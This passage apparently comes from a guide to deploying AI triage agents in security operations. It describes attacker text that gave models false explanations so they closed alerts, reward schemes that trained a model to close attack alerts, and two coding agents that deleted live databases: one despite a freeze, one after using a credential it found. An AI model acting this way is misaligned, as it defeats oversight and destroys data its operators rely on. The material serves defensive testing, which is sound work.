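The most detailed evidence on false explanations comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which simulates a company with 200 employees, 343 devices and 23 internal services, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The simulation produces about 415,000 log events a day from 35 sources. It includes 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembles them, such as engineers using emergency access during a real outage. Because the simulator generates every event, Canale knows which ones belong to an attack.

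Detection software combines weak signals about each person, device or service into a risk score between 0 and 1, and raises an alert when the score is high enough. A language model then receives the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the person's role and usual working hours. The model can close the alert or leave it for an analyst.

In the main triage test, the simulated company suffered 73 attacks, and the detection software raised alerts about 39 of them. The table shows what reached analysts under different arrangements. An attack counts as lost if the model closed every alert about it.

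| | False positives per day | Detected attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection software alone | 32.7 | |
| With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model | 2.7 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| With Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| With Gemini 4 as an agent that runs its own searches | 9.3 | 9 of 39 (23%) |

On their own, the two models removed about 90% of the false positives, but they also removed 31% to 44% of the detected attacks. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure alone. Every event the models cited was real, so checking their citations would not have caught these mistakes.

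### An attacker who tries again

Canale first added fixed commands to the fields an attacker can write to. They had almost no effect. The commands caused Flash-Lite to close one attack but kept it from closing three others, and they did not cause Gemini 4 to close any.

He then used a second model as the attacker. It wrote a text, received only the verdict, and tried again if the alert stayed open. The texts that got the alert closed were false explanations, typically claiming that someone had approved the activity or that it was a routine check.

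| | Flash-Lite, 46 attack cases | Gemini 4, 28 attack cases |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without any added text | 19 | 4 |
| Also closed after one attempt | 6 | 4 |
| Also closed within four attempts | 10 | 4 |
| Also closed within eight attempts | 15 | not tested |

Flash-Lite closed 34 of the 46 cases within eight attempts. A test that gave the attacker only one attempt would have found fewer than half of the cases where false explanations worked. Gemini 4 was much harder to mislead, but false explanations still doubled the number of attack cases it closed.

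The test is harsh in letting the attacker see the verdicts, which a real attacker usually can't do in a SOC. But a real attacker may be able to buy the same product and practise on it. The attacking model was also small, and a stronger model or a skilled person might do better. Failed attempts are risky for the attacker, since more than 80% of all attempts led the model being tested to call the case malicious.

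### Training that taught a model to close alerts

Some companies may prefer to run their own small model so that their logs stay on their own systems. Canale trained one such model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts that excluded ten attack types, then tested it on 83 alerts of those types. After one round of training on correct answers, the model wrongly closed 36% of these alerts.

Next he used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens those that earn the most points. All six runs made the model worse on the unseen types, where it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of attack alerts. A second round of training on correct answers, without reinforcement learning, lowered the figure to 13%.

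The scoring scheme suggests a reason. The model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. For sending an alert to a person, it earned 0.5 if the alert was an attack and nothing if it was harmless. If p is the probability that an alert is an attack, the expected scores are:

- closing it: (1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p
- sending it to a person: (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0.5 = 0.5p

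Closing an alert earns more whenever the probability of an attack is below 40%. The scheme therefore rewards a model for closing an alert it considers 35% likely to be an attack, which few security managers would accept.

Canale couldn't confirm this explanation. When he made the penalty for closing an attack five times as large, wrongful closures fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in another. In a separate run where training had covered every attack type, reinforcement learning reduced wrongful closures from 27% to 16%. Buyers should ask whether a vendor used reinforcement learning, how it scored closed attacks, and how well the agent handles attack types it wasn't trained on.

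### A fixed policy that decides before the model

Canale's remedy was to limit in advance what the model may close. He also improved the detection software, which now passed risk from one account or device to others linked to it. The fixed policy has three rules:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its isolated environment, go straight to analysts.
2. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more also go to analysts, and the model never sees them.
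3. The model may close any other alert only if it judges it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

He tested this system on three simulated two-day periods with 209 attacks. The detection software found 127 attacks, or 61%. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the other 25 depended on it. With Gemini 4, all 25 also reached analysts, and false positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but each of those attacks had at least one other alert that stayed open.

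By the 3/n rule, losing none of 25 attacks is still compatible with a loss rate of about 12%. After settling on the design, Canale generated three new periods. At the same 5.8 false positives a day, the system kept 57% of the attacks, and Gemini 4 lost 4 of the 23 that depended on it. Over all six periods, Gemini 4 lost 4 of 48, or about 8%.

The policy doesn't make every model safe. When Canale replaced Gemini 4 with the small model after one round of training, 15 of the 25 attacks succeeded. The small model gave every answer a confidence of 0.9, so the third rule never stopped it. Before building a rule on an agent's stated confidence, a company should check that the confidence varies and is lower when the agent is wrong.

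The adaptive attacker targeted seven of the attacks that depended on Gemini 4 and hid none of them. It got an alert closed twice, but each time another alert about the same attack stayed open, and that alert contained no text the attacker could write. Seven attempts are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, since an attacker who succeeds a third of the time would fail all seven in about 6% of tests.

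The system's weakest result was on the ten attack types that Canale hadn't used to tune the detection rules. It found 14 of the 81 attacks of these types, or 17%, compared with 88% for the types used in tuning. Using Gemini 4 changed neither rate. An agent can't triage an attack that raises no alert, so a company that tests only the agent could get a good score while most attacks of new types go unnoticed.

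Canale worked alone. In his simulated company, every system logs what it should and the records link up correctly, so he describes his positive results as best cases. The company also suffers about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one of its size. When he ran his detection methods on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, they found the staged intrusion only once within a limit of 100 false positives a day. The 61% is therefore not a forecast for a real SOC. The losses from triage and false explanations are more worrying, because they occurred even though the model had unusually complete information.

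### Automatic containment in the simulation

Canale also simulated letting the model's verdict trigger containment. He used the same 73 attacks as in the main triage test and compared a person reviewing every alert with an automatic system. The automatic system immediately isolated the account or device if the model classified an alert as malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts the model classified as benign and sent the rest to a person.

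| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 of 73 | 17 of 73 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by people per day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was about three times as fast but contained roughly half as many attacks. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, and the 17 contained automatically may have been easier, so automatic containment would not necessarily have ended a given attack 20 minutes sooner.

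Of the 16 automatic actions a day, two hit harmless targets, such as an engineer dealing with an outage. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this to 1.3 out of 14, which is still about 9%. A company with these results would save 70 reviews a day but would have to accept 15 more uncontained attacks over the test period. Canale concludes that automatic action suits only a narrow set of cases where the evidence is strong and a mistake does little damage.

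### NIST's draft list of attacks on agents

Testers need common terms for the attacks they try so that they can compare tests. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft new edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning*, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. According to the OECD, the 2025 edition already covered the security of agents and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker's text reaches the model through material it reads. The new draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of them. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

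NIST intends the catalogue as a common language for later standards and guides. The public can comment on the draft until 18 December 2026, so a company that uses the draft's terms now should record which version it used. For each test, the company can note what the attacker wanted, what they could write and what they knew about the agent.

### A test plan

The testers should be people who didn't set up the agent, either company staff or an outside firm. They should know which product the company uses and see its verdicts, since a determined attacker could practice on a copy of it. A language model can generate and revise texts for them, as in Canale's study, but people should also write some, because they know what would sound like a plausible explanation at that company.

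The company lists every field that reaches the agent, along with who can write to that field and which record could expose a false claim in it.

| Text the agent reads | Who can write it | Record to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses, user-agent strings, attempted usernames | Anyone on the internet | Server's own record of what it did in response |
| Email text and attachment names | Anyone on the internet | Mail server's checks on the sender |
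| Program names and command lines | An intruder on a machine | Software inventory and the file's digital fingerprint |
| Ticket comments and reasons for emergency access | An intruder with a stolen account, or an insider | Approved changes, on-call list, a call to the supposed approver |
| Summaries of earlier cases | Anyone whose text an agent copied into them | Original logs |

The record helps only if the attacker can't also write to it. For example, a ticket number proves little if the attacker could have opened the ticket.

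Testers first run each staged attack several times without added text, as in the ordinary test, because verdicts can change for reasons unrelated to the text. About 10% did in Canale's comparison. The testers then add a text, check the verdict and revise the text, up to a fixed limit of, say, eight attempts per attack. They should try commands, false authority and false explanations in every field, and report how many attacks the agent missed after one, four and eight attempts. When a text works, they repeat it a few times to rule out chance.

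The test also needs alerts about harmless activity with true explanations, such as real maintenance with a real ticket. An agent that rejects every explanation would resist all the attacks but send analysts many false alarms.

Model costs are unlikely to be an obstacle. Canale paid less than one cent per verdict, so running each of 60 attacks eight times would cost under $5 at his prices, though a commercial agent may cost more. Staging the attacks accounts for most of the expense.

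**What counts as a pass.** These limits would be reasonable:

- No forbidden action takes effect, and no data reaches the testers' server. A single case fails the test.
- Every alert that the fixed policy reserves for people reaches a person, whatever the text says. Ordinary program code enforces this rule, so any exception is a bug.
- Added text makes the agent lose no more than 5% of the attacks it would otherwise have caught. To show this with 95% confidence, the testers need about 60 distinct attacks that the agent catches without the text, and it must still catch all of them after eight attempts each.
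- Each summary of an attack contains enough of the evidence that an analyst who reads nothing else would investigate.
- The false-escalation rate on the honest alerts stays within the limit from the ordinary test.

Suppose the agent misses 3 of 63 attacks without the added text and 9 with it, including the same 3. The text made it miss 6 of the 60 attacks it had caught, or 10%, so the agent fails the test. The company should report both the 3 original misses and the 6 caused by the text, because they are separate problems.

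If false explanations in one field cause most of the losses, the company can require the agent to check that field against the record in the table. Where no such record exists, the fixed policy can send the alert to a person whenever the agent's only reason for closing it is text an attacker could have written. Narrow permissions limit the damage from any text that still misleads the agent. Retests should include new texts as well as the ones that worked before, since a vendor can easily block a known sentence without making the agent harder to mislead.

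## Setting what the agent may do alone and releasing it in stages

Testing shows how often an agent is wrong, but the harm from a wrong verdict depends on what the agent is allowed to do in response. A company therefore has to set an authority level for each action, enforce it with controls the model can't change, and raise it only when the evidence supports it.

### Five authority levels

An authority level defines what an agent may do without asking. Five are enough for most companies:

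- Read: the agent searches logs and gathers evidence for an analyst.
- Recommend: it also gives a verdict and proposes an action, which an analyst carries out from their own account.
- Act after approval: it prepares the action, waits for a person to agree, and then carries it out.
- Act and report: it acts at once and tells a named person, who checks the case within a set time, such as 30 minutes, and can undo the action.
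- Act alone: it acts and logs what it did, and people check only a sample.

"Recommend" and "act after approval" can look the same to an analyst, who clicks a button either way, but they give the agent different permissions. An agent that only recommends has no permission to isolate a laptop, so an attacker who deceives it still has to get past the analyst. An agent that acts after approval gets that permission, at least briefly, and a flaw in the approval software could let it act without anyone's consent.

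Autonomy levels apply to individual actions, so one agent can have several. It might close alerts about mail logins on its own but still need approval to disable an account.

### Choosing a level for each action

The right level depends on whether someone can undo the action, how many systems an error could affect, and how much harm waiting for a person could cause. The table applies these criteria to five actions. The levels are suggestions, since no law or standard assigns them.

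| Action | Undoing it | Reach of an error | Cost of waiting | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Easy, but only if someone notices the mistake | One alert, or every alert of that type | Analysts' time | Act alone, for alert types on which the agent has passed its tests |
| Isolating a laptop | Minutes | One employee | High if malware is spreading | Act and report |
| Disabling an administrator | Minutes, if another administrator is available | Every system that person runs | High | Act after approval |
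| Blocking a payment server | Minutes, but lost sales don't come back | All customers | Varies | Act after approval, by someone who can answer for the lost sales |
| Deleting data | Impossible without a separate backup | Everyone who uses the data | Usually low | Recommend |

Disabling an administrator account needs approval partly because attackers can trigger it. If an agent locks any administrator account that looks compromised, an intruder can make them all look compromised and lock out the people who would respond. The company should also keep at least two emergency accounts that the agent can't change.

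An agent almost never needs to delete data to stop an attack. It can move a malicious file to a place where nobody can run it, which also preserves the evidence.

The target machine matters as well. A laptop that controls a laboratory instrument should be treated like a server, so the company needs a list of machines that the agent may isolate. A list of forbidden machines is less safe because someone will forget to add one.

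### When acting without asking pays

A simple calculation can check these choices. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, D the cost of a wrongful action, and L the loss that the company avoids by not waiting for a person. If the agent acts at once, the expected cost is (1 − p) × D, because D arises only when the activity was harmless. If it waits, the expected cost is p × L. Acting without asking is cheaper when

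p > D / (D + L).

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs $500 in lost work and help-desk time, and that waiting an hour during a real attack costs $20,000. The threshold is 500 / 20,500, or about 2.4%, so the agent should isolate the laptop if the chance of a real attack is higher than that, even if the laptop is probably clean. If wrongly blocking a payment server costs $400,000 in sales and waiting during a real attack costs $100,000, the threshold is 400,000 / 500,000, or 80%.

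The formula leaves out the disruption from a block during a real attack, because a person would have ordered the same block a little later. The dollar figures are assumptions. Each system's owner can best estimate D, and the company's past incidents give some idea of L.

Faster approval can make autonomy unnecessary. If the $20,000 loss builds up evenly over the hour, a five-minute wait costs only $1,667, and the laptop threshold rises to 23%. An analyst on the night shift may therefore be a good alternative to an agent that acts alone. However, losses don't always build up evenly. Ransomware, for example, does most of its damage once it starts encrypting files.

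A narrower action has the opposite effect because mistakes cost less. If the agent could block only the suspicious connection to the payment server, a mistake might cost $5,000 instead of $400,000. If the narrow block stopped the attack equally well, the threshold would then fall from 80% to 4.8%.

An agent can also exceed a low threshold and still lose the company money. In a SOC where one alert in 1,000 comes from an attack, AIDA, the agent with a challenger and a judge, would have a precision of 7.6%, well above the 2.4% threshold. If each of its 1,270 escalations per 100,000 alerts led to the isolation of a different laptop, the 1,173 wrongful isolations would cost about $590,000 and the 97 correct ones would avoid losses of $1.94 million. But one attack usually sets off many alerts. If the 97 came from ten attacks and one isolation was enough to stop each attack, the company would avoid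 only $200,000 in losses and lose money overall. So p has to be the probability that a given isolation prevents damage, and a company should estimate it by counting attacks rather than alerts.

The formula also treats each mistake as separate. If an update to a common program makes a thousand laptops look infected, isolating them all costs far more than $500 each, because the company stops working. A fixed cap prevents this. For example, the agent may isolate five laptops an hour and must ask before isolating a sixth.

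Closing an alert needs a different calculation because the expensive mistake is closing one that comes from a real attack. Having an analyst read an alert for 20 minutes at $50 an hour costs about $17. If a missed attack costs $100,000 more than one an analyst catches, letting an agent close alerts alone saves money only if fewer than one in 6,000 of the alerts it closes comes from an attack. With the same mix of alerts, AIDA would meet this limit if it did as well as in the laboratory, since about one in 30,000 of the alerts it closed would come from an attack. An agent with a miss rate of 20% and a false-escalation rate of 10% would not meet it, because the figure would be one in 4,500. The loss from closing an alert is much smaller in a SOC where nobody would have read it anyway.

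### Why a model's confidence is not a probability

Many agents give a confidence with each verdict, but this number is not necessarily a good estimate of p. A language model produces "0.9" in the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing ensures that verdicts with this number are right nine times out of ten. The small model in Canale's simulation gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer.

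The company sorts the agent's past verdicts by stated confidence and has people check which alerts were real. This shows how often the agent was right at each level of confidence. The table shows a possible result for 1,000 alerts that a hypothetical agent called malicious.

| Stated confidence | Alerts | Real attacks | Measured probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 0.80 to 0.94 | 300 | 45 | 15% |
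| 0.50 to 0.79 | 500 | 10 | 2% |

This agent could isolate laptops without approval whenever its confidence was at least 0.80, because 15% is above the 2.4% threshold. It always needed approval to block the payment server. A company that trusted the agent's stated confidence would have let it block the server without approval at 0.95, and 40% of those blocks would have been mistakes.

The alerts used to measure precision have to come from the live queue. AIDA's 95% precision in the laboratory would be high enough to let an agent block a payment server on its own, but the 7.6% expected where attacks are rare would not. A new model version also makes the old table invalid.

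Evidence that an agent meets a high threshold may take years to collect. An agent that is right 80% of the time has about a 4% chance of getting 14 cases in a row right, so a company needs at least 14 correct proposals in a row before it can be reasonably sure that the agent exceeds 80%. Few companies see that many attacks on their payment servers, so most should leave this decision to people, however good the agent seems.

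### Two agents that deleted live databases

Written instructions are not enough to keep an agent within its permitted level of autonomy, as two companies found with coding agents. Both accounts come mainly from the companies' founders.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from the development platform Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, but it evidently did not block the agent's commands. Replit later began to separate test databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent working on one could not reach the other.

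PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database in April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the failure in a post that ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* covers. The company was using the coding agent Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026).

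Gizmochina reports that the agent searched PocketOS's code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's database. PocketOS hadn't meant to give the agent this access. Someone had created the token for a limited job, such as managing web domains, but it gave almost complete control. The backups were on the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the most recent usable copy was about three months old. IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and advises companies to treat agents as privileged identities, restrict actions according to their impact, and keep backups isolated.

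An approval button in Cursor might not have helped if it covered only the agent's official tools. A company therefore has to check every credential the agent can reach, including those it wasn't given. This is harder for a security agent than for a coding agent because its job is to read tickets and logs, where employees paste passwords and programs write tokens. Before the agent starts, the company should search these tickets and logs for credentials, cancel any it finds, and block the agent's network access to systems it doesn't need. Testers can also plant a decoy token that gives no access but raises an alarm when anyone tries it.

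### Enforcing the limits outside the model

Most of the controls that would have stopped both agents are old. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, argues that companies are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have tried to prevent for decades. It lists shared passwords, keys that never expire, overly broad access, and agents that run under an employee's account.

Each agent needs its own identity. If an agent uses an analyst's account to disable an administrator's account, the log records the action under the analyst's name, and nobody can tell later which of them decided to do it. The company also can't revoke the agent's access without locking out the analyst.

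The agent's credentials should expire quickly. Many programs use bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. If a token lasts five minutes instead of a year, it is often useless by the time anyone finds it in a log. NIST also recommends Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key so that a copy of the token alone doesn't work. In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens.

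Together, these controls would work as follows when an agent wants to isolate a laptop:

1. The agent's software proves its identity to a policy service, which is ordinary program code, and asks to isolate one named laptop.
2. The policy service looks up the authority level for this action. It checks that the laptop is on the permitted list and that the agent hasn't reached its hourly cap. If the action needs approval, the service waits for a person.
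3. It issues a token that is valid for five minutes and only for isolating that laptop.
4. The company's device management tool checks the token and isolates the laptop. It records the agent, the case, the time and any approver in a log that the agent can't change.

The software around the model holds the token and keeps it out of the model's input, so an injected command can't make the model reveal it. The model can still select the wrong laptop, but it can't exceed the cap or reach a server.

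The agent's tools should also be narrow. A tool that accepts any command is risky even if the agent's instructions permit only three commands, so it's safer to build a separate tool for each of the three. The tool that isolates laptops should not be able to change the permitted list.

NIST warns against making up for broad permissions with constant approval requests, because people who get too many start to click "allow" without reading them. These requests are best kept for the few actions where a person's judgement can change the outcome.

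Each agent also needs a named owner who is responsible for what it may do. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that has no owner and reuses an old account with broad permissions. Within two weeks it places orders beyond its authority and changes suppliers' bank details, and the company has to piece together what happened from chat records and tool logs. For a SOC agent, the owner would approve the permitted actions, review the permissions and sign off each increase in authority. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the agent should return to read-only access. Companies seem to be adopting the idea. *Identity security for AI agents* (Anthony, 2026) reports that businesses at Navigate 2026, an industry conference, were moving to named human owners and to access granted only when a task needs it.

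No finished NIST standard covers agent identity yet. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) began with a concept paper in February 2026, in which it asked basic questions such as how AI agents differ from other software agents. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a blog post from October, sets out principles for the systems that manage these identities. These tenets are advice, and nobody certifies products against them. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments. A buyer can ask a vendor which tenets its product follows and have it demonstrate each one, but should not accept "NIST-compliant agent identity" as an answer.

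### What the CrowdStrike outage shows about staged release

Even a well-tested change can fail unexpectedly, so it matters how many machines it reaches first. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its security software. The computers crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed treatment.

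No AI agent was involved. According to CrowdStrike's own review, a new type of detection rule required 21 inputs, but the software on the computers supplied only 20. A bug in the program that checked rule files before release let this one through.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Staff often had to restart them one at a time and delete the file by hand. An action that can be undone in five minutes on one laptop can take weeks to undo on ten thousand, especially if it also disables the tool needed to reverse it.

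CrowdStrike released the file to everyone at once. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since introduced staged releases for this kind of file.

Some customers believed they already had this protection because they had chosen to run an older version of the software, so that others would find the faults first. But the setting applied only to new versions of the program, not to configuration files. Buyers of an AI agent should ask the vendor whether their release settings cover every part that can change, including the model, its instructions, its tools and its detection rules. If the vendor can change any of these for all customers at once, a customer's own staged release offers little protection.

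### Shadow running

After the offline tests, the agent runs in shadow mode on live alerts. Analysts work as before and don't see the agent's conclusions. The agent's account is read-only, and its software records each action the agent would have taken, such as "isolate this laptop at 10:42".

Afterwards, the company compares the agent's verdicts with the analyst's. Where they differ, someone else investigates the alert without knowing which verdict was the agent's. That person should also check a random sample of the alerts that both closed, since both can miss the same attack.

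Shadow running measures false escalations and the investigation load well, because harmless alerts are plentiful, but it measures the miss rate poorly because attacks are rare. A SOC with 1,000 alerts a day gets 28,000 in a four-week trial. If one in 1,000 comes from an attack, that is 28 alerts, perhaps from only two or three attacks. Testers should stage further attacks on live systems during the trial, without telling the analysts on duty. The trial should also include busy or unusual periods, such as the end of a financial quarter or the day the company installs updates, because unusual but harmless activity is most common then.

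The recorded actions also provide the first realistic estimate of p. Suppose the agent would have isolated 40 laptops and investigators find that 10 of these cases were real attacks. The measured probability is 25%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 13% to 41%. That whole range is above the 2.4% threshold, which assumed an hour's wait. If an analyst can approve within five minutes, the threshold rises to 23%, and the estimate is not enough because the true figure could be lower than that.

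A shadow run can't show what effects an action would have had. If isolating a certain laptop would stop the warehouse printers, for example, the company won't find out until someone isolates it.

### From recommendations to wider action

The table shows the whole sequence for isolating laptops. A company would go through the sequence separately for each action. The numbers are starting points to adjust, since no official guidance sets them.

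| Stage | What the agent may do | Before it enters | Grounds for demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Read, with its verdicts hidden | It has passed the ordinary and injection tests, and the policy service has blocked test actions outside its limits | It uses a decoy token or tries to get around a block |
| Recommendation | Propose isolations to analysts | Four weeks of shadow running, with the miss rate on staged attacks and the investigation load within the limits | It exceeds either limit in a monthly test, or leaves an attack out of a summary |
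| Limited action | Isolate any of 50 laptops and report, up to three a day | At least 40 proposals, with a measured p clearly above the threshold, and staff have practised undoing an isolation | Its measured p falls below the threshold, or an isolation takes more than 15 minutes to undo |
| Wider action | The same on 500 laptops, then on all permitted laptops, up to five an hour | 60 isolations, drills included, without serious side effects | Any of the above, or one mistake that costs more than an agreed sum |

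An agent that tries to get around a block should go back to offline testing, whatever stage it has reached. If the company moves an agent back for one of the other reasons, one stage is usually enough.

During the recommendation stage, analysts see the agent's verdict and may follow it, so their agreement is no longer independent evidence that the verdict is right. The company can hide the verdict for a random 10% of alerts until the analyst has decided, and measure agreement on those.

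Small groups of machines are safe but produce little evidence. If the agent isolates one laptop in 1,000 each week, it will act on a group of 50 about once in 20 weeks. The table therefore counts drills, in which testers imitate an attack on a laptop and let the agent respond. By the 3/n rule, 60 isolations without a serious side effect suggest that fewer than 5% of isolations cause one. The 50 laptops should come from every department. IT staff make patient volunteers, but their laptops run unusual software, so success on them would be weak evidence of how the agent would perform on the sales team's laptops.

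Raising an agent's authority should take weeks and need the owner's signature, but any shift leader should be able to lower it in a minute without calling a meeting. To lower it, the shift leader changes the level in the policy service, so the agent's next request for a token fails regardless of the model's instructions.

A new model version has to pass the tests before the agent may act alone with it. If the vendor allows it, the company can keep using the old version while the new one runs in shadow mode on the same alerts. If the vendor replaces the old version at once, the agent should go back to only recommending actions until the new version has passed.

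Demoting an agent also requires enough people to take over its work. If the 18 analysts left in the staffing example had to read every alert, they would have 333 hours of work a day and only 144 working hours to do it. Managers who know this will hesitate to demote a failing agent. A company should therefore keep its former analysts or an outside firm available until the agent has been through at least one demotion, even a practice one, and should subtract the cost of doing so from the expected saving.

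## Designing human review that catches errors

Every stage of the release plan depends on people catching the agent's mistakes, whether they approve an isolation, check it half an hour later or reread a sample of closed alerts. In experiments, people often miss a machine's mistakes even when they can see the evidence. A company therefore has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, as well as how many the agent makes.

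### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer is a safeguard only if they have enough time, evidence that doesn't come from the agent, the skill to judge that evidence, and the power to overrule the agent.

People rely more on AI when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far an AI's suggestions shifted pathologists' estimates and found that the shift grew under time pressure. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance as the greatest of five risks in almost every interview. The practitioners blamed time pressure, fatigue, inexperience and feeling less ownership of a decision shared with a machine. One manager described how people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then keep skipping reviews until the model is making the decisions without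 anyone noticing.

The agent's own account of its work is weak evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. In one case, the user believed the agent's log, which listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the cart showed only two. The team then designed a clearer display and tested it with twelve participants, who found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A SOC reviewer should therefore use the agent's summary only to find the original log records, and check those directly.

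Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

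To overrule an agent, reviewers first need the right permissions. Microsoft tells customers to give the staff who monitor its triage agent at least the same permissions as the agent. Analysts can change its verdict on any alert, but the agent learns only from corrections to email alerts, and only if the analyst takes a separate step. Reviewers also need managers who let them disagree with the agent. An analyst who has to explain every disagreement to a supervisor, or whose bonus depends on clearing the queue, will soon stop disagreeing.

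### Before, during or after the action

Companies can require a person to approve each action before the agent takes it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists variants in which the reviewer can edit the action before approving it, decide on a group of related actions at once, or get a request only when the agent's confidence is low. The last variant fails if the agent is always confident, as the small model was in Canale's simulation.

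A person can instead watch the agent work and intervene. Steve Tidwell, who directs threat management in the aerospace industry, prefers this approach. In Security Management's *The Authority Gap*, he argues that people can't keep up with an agent's individual decisions and end up approving them without scrutiny, so they should supervise its rules and limits. He offers no data. Watching works only if the person can react before the damage is done, so it suits isolating a laptop but not deleting a database.

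Checking a sample afterwards takes the least work, but a 5% sample can catch at most 5% of the agent's mistakes. Sampling is mainly a slow way to measure how often the agent makes them. If one in 4,500 closed alerts comes from an attack, a team that rechecks 40 a day will come across one of these about every 112 days.

### Microsoft's trial with 167 analysts

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook a problem the machine didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses the standard terms for these mistakes, errors of commission and errors of omission. A Microsoft trial tested analysts with false alarms and missed attacks.

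Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, reports on 167 outside security analysts, whom his team at Microsoft randomly assigned to three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) saw emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and the emails it judged malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) got the emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an agent was involved.

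Each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, drawn from a set of 93. Experts had found 11 of the 93 to be malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to plant errors to test whether analysts would catch them. For a fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, he changed the verdict to "not malicious" and attached the agent's explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email.

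Each set of 25 emails had five malicious and 20 harmless ones, with a wrong verdict planted on one of each kind. Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and recognising a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

With the agent, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks caught, rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume that the agent closes every email it considers harmless without an analyst seeing it. Microsoft's product works this way, but in the trial the aware group judged all 25 emails, so Bono calculated the gains by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. He attributes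 83% of the gain in speed to the shorter queue and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

Both figures also assume an agent that makes no mistakes. Its perfect score comes from a test with only 11 malicious emails, so its true miss rate could be as high as 24%. According to Bono, precision and the share of attacks caught were both close to 80% in Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. At that accuracy, the gain in speed falls to 5.0 times and the gain in F1 to 48%. Analysts and agent together would then catch 70% of attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono found no significant difference and concluded that the gains did not reduce protection, but his figures are also compatible with a loss of around 15 percentage points.

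### When the agent's verdict was wrong

The next table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer when they judged every email themselves.

| Email and agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless, agent correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless, agent said "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent said "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

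The share of missed attacks rose from 17% to 46% when analysts were given a wrong "not malicious" verdict. Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect, and analysts did not simply accept them.

Bono concludes that the agent should close these emails on its own, because analysts mostly agree with it anyway and reading the emails takes time. Their agreement could also mean that review is a weak check when reviewers have already seen the agent's verdict. In that case, the company should change the review instead of dropping it. The table uses Bono's percentages to estimate what each arrangement would achieve with the trial's mix of emails. The last row assumes that analysts who can't see a verdict do as well as the control group.

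| Arrangement | Attacks missed | Harmless emails called malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Agent closes 20 of 25 emails unseen | 30% | 3% |
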